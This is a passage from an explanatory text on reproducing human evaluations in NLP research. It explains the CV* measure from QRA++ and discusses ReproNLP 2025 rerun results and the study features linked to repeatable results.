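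They therefore wrote to all 116 papers' authors, and 39% replied. After several rounds of questions, they had complete details for experiments in 15 papers (13%). Authors who replied but couldn't help had most often changed jobs and not kept the files. *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* (Thomson, Reiter and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers' views and experience are moving towards better practice. But Mei and colleagues found gaps in reporting in papers from 2024 and 2025, so habits seem to change slowly.

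The flaws and missing details made it impossible to repeat the experiments exactly. In later rounds, when nobody could establish how the original researchers had done something, the project agreed on a sensible substitute for every laboratory repeating that experiment to use.

### Scoring how close two results are

No two panels will give exactly the same scores, so a verdict of "reproduced" or "not reproduced" depends on how close is close enough. Belz (2025), in *QRA++*, proposes measures of degree instead. For a single score, such as an approval rate, the measure is a version of the coefficient of variation:

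CV* = 100 × (1 + 1/(4n)) × s*/|m|

Here n is the number of runs, m is their mean and s* is their standard deviation, corrected for small samples. With two runs, CV* is almost exactly the gap between them as a percentage of their mean. If a rerun of the adviser study found 55% approval instead of 65%, the gap would be 10 points, the mean 60% and CV* about 17. Scales that don't start at zero must first be shifted so that they do, so a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5 counts as 3. For human evaluations, the project treats CV* values up to about 10 as good, from 10 to 30 as medium and above 30 as poor.

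CV* depends on what researchers choose to count. If they counted rejections in the same two adviser studies, the rates would be 35% and 45%, and CV* would be 25 instead of 17. CV* also includes ordinary sampling variation, so a medium score doesn't show that anyone made a mistake. Under the variance shares assumed earlier for the adviser, two flawless studies of the same 20 answers with different panels of 12 would have an average CV* of about 12.

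Belz compares systems using correlations between the two studies' scores and the share of system pairs that both studies rank in the same order. When the results are labels, Belz uses agreement coefficients and treats each study as one rater.

### What the reruns found

ReproNLP is a series of exercises in which laboratories repeat published evaluations and pool the results. *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2025) reports eight new reruns of six experiments.

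A rerun of Hosking and Lapata's experiment on paraphrasing systems produced very similar results. Raters saw two paraphrases of a sentence and chose the one closer to it in meaning. Each system's score can range from −100 to 100.

| System | Original | First rerun | Second rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 58 | 57 | 57 |
| Separator | −6 | −3 | 1 |
| Latent BoW | −12 | −9 | −13 |
| DiPS | −39 | −46 | −45 |

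The average CV* was 4.1, and all three studies ranked the four systems in the same order. Arvan and Parde (2025), in *ReproHum*, ran one of the reruns and had to change their recruitment method and platform. Their raters agreed only moderately, but the averages barely changed.

An experiment by August and colleagues on definitions of scientific terms did not replicate well. Two people checked each definition for factual errors, and the table shows the share in which both found one.

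| System | Original | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 16% | 57% |
| GeDi | 33% | 51% |
| DExperts | 67% | 54% |

The system with the fewest errors in the original study had the most in the rerun. The average CV* was 59, and only one of the three pairs of systems kept its order. Under a looser rule, which counted an error if either person found one, all three systems scored 78% in the rerun.

Belz and colleagues then gave the task to language models, which ranked the systems in the same order as the original study. The researchers conclude that the original result was probably closer to the truth, though they don't claim to know why the rerun differed. They may be right, but language models can make the same mistakes as one another about science, so judgments from a third pair of qualified people would be better evidence.

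A rerun can also reproduce a study's ranking but not its scores. In an experiment by Yao and colleagues, five people used a 1-to-5 scale to rate the readability of questions and answers about children's stories.

| Source | Original | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 4.95 | 4.38 |
| Yao and colleagues' system | 4.71 | 3.85 |
| Older system | 4.08 | 3.14 |

The new panel ranked the systems in the same order but rated them more strictly. If the researchers had defined success as an average of at least 4, both systems would have passed in the original study and failed in the rerun. A change of panel can therefore alter whether a system passes a threshold without altering which system scores higher.

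The other experiments had mixed results. In one, the system that scored highest in the original scored lowest in the rerun, and only 6 of 15 pairs of systems kept their order. In another, which compared two summarising systems, the system that did better in the original also did better in one rerun but not in the other. Anyone who had seen only one of those reruns would have misjudged how settled the question was.

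### Features of studies that repeated well

The 2025 report also combines 26 sets of evaluations from three years of ReproNLP. Those with more raters tended to be more repeatable. Of the 14 with at least seven raters, 13 had a CV* below 23, while most of the rest had a higher CV*. But three evaluations from one paper scored below 10 with only three raters each, so a large panel isn't essential.

Simpler questions also tended to give more repeatable results. Of the nine sets in the report's table with a CV* below 11, seven gave raters three or fewer possible answers. The two sets with the highest CV*, at 85 and 150, both required raters to count things in a text, such as contradicted facts or redundancies. Belz and colleagues also note that judgements requiring more thought tended to be less repeatable.

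Comparisons between outputs had an average CV* of 16, against 23 for direct ratings. This difference could easily be chance, since there were 11 evaluations of one kind and 10 of the other, and their CV* values ranged from 1 to 59. Part of it may also come from how comparisons are scored. When raters must pick a winner and a loser, the systems' scores always add up to about zero, so a stricter panel can't lower them all. Removing differences in strictness is an advantage, but it also leaves less variation for CV* to measure.

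Nobody assigned these features at random, and they tend to occur together. Experiments with many raters often use online workers, who usually get simple tasks. The rerun experiments were also cheap enough to repeat and had helpful authors, so other experiments may replicate less well. The adviser study has 12 raters and a question with two possible answers, both of which count in its favour. But its raters judged only one system, so a stricter panel in a rerun would directly lower the approval rate.
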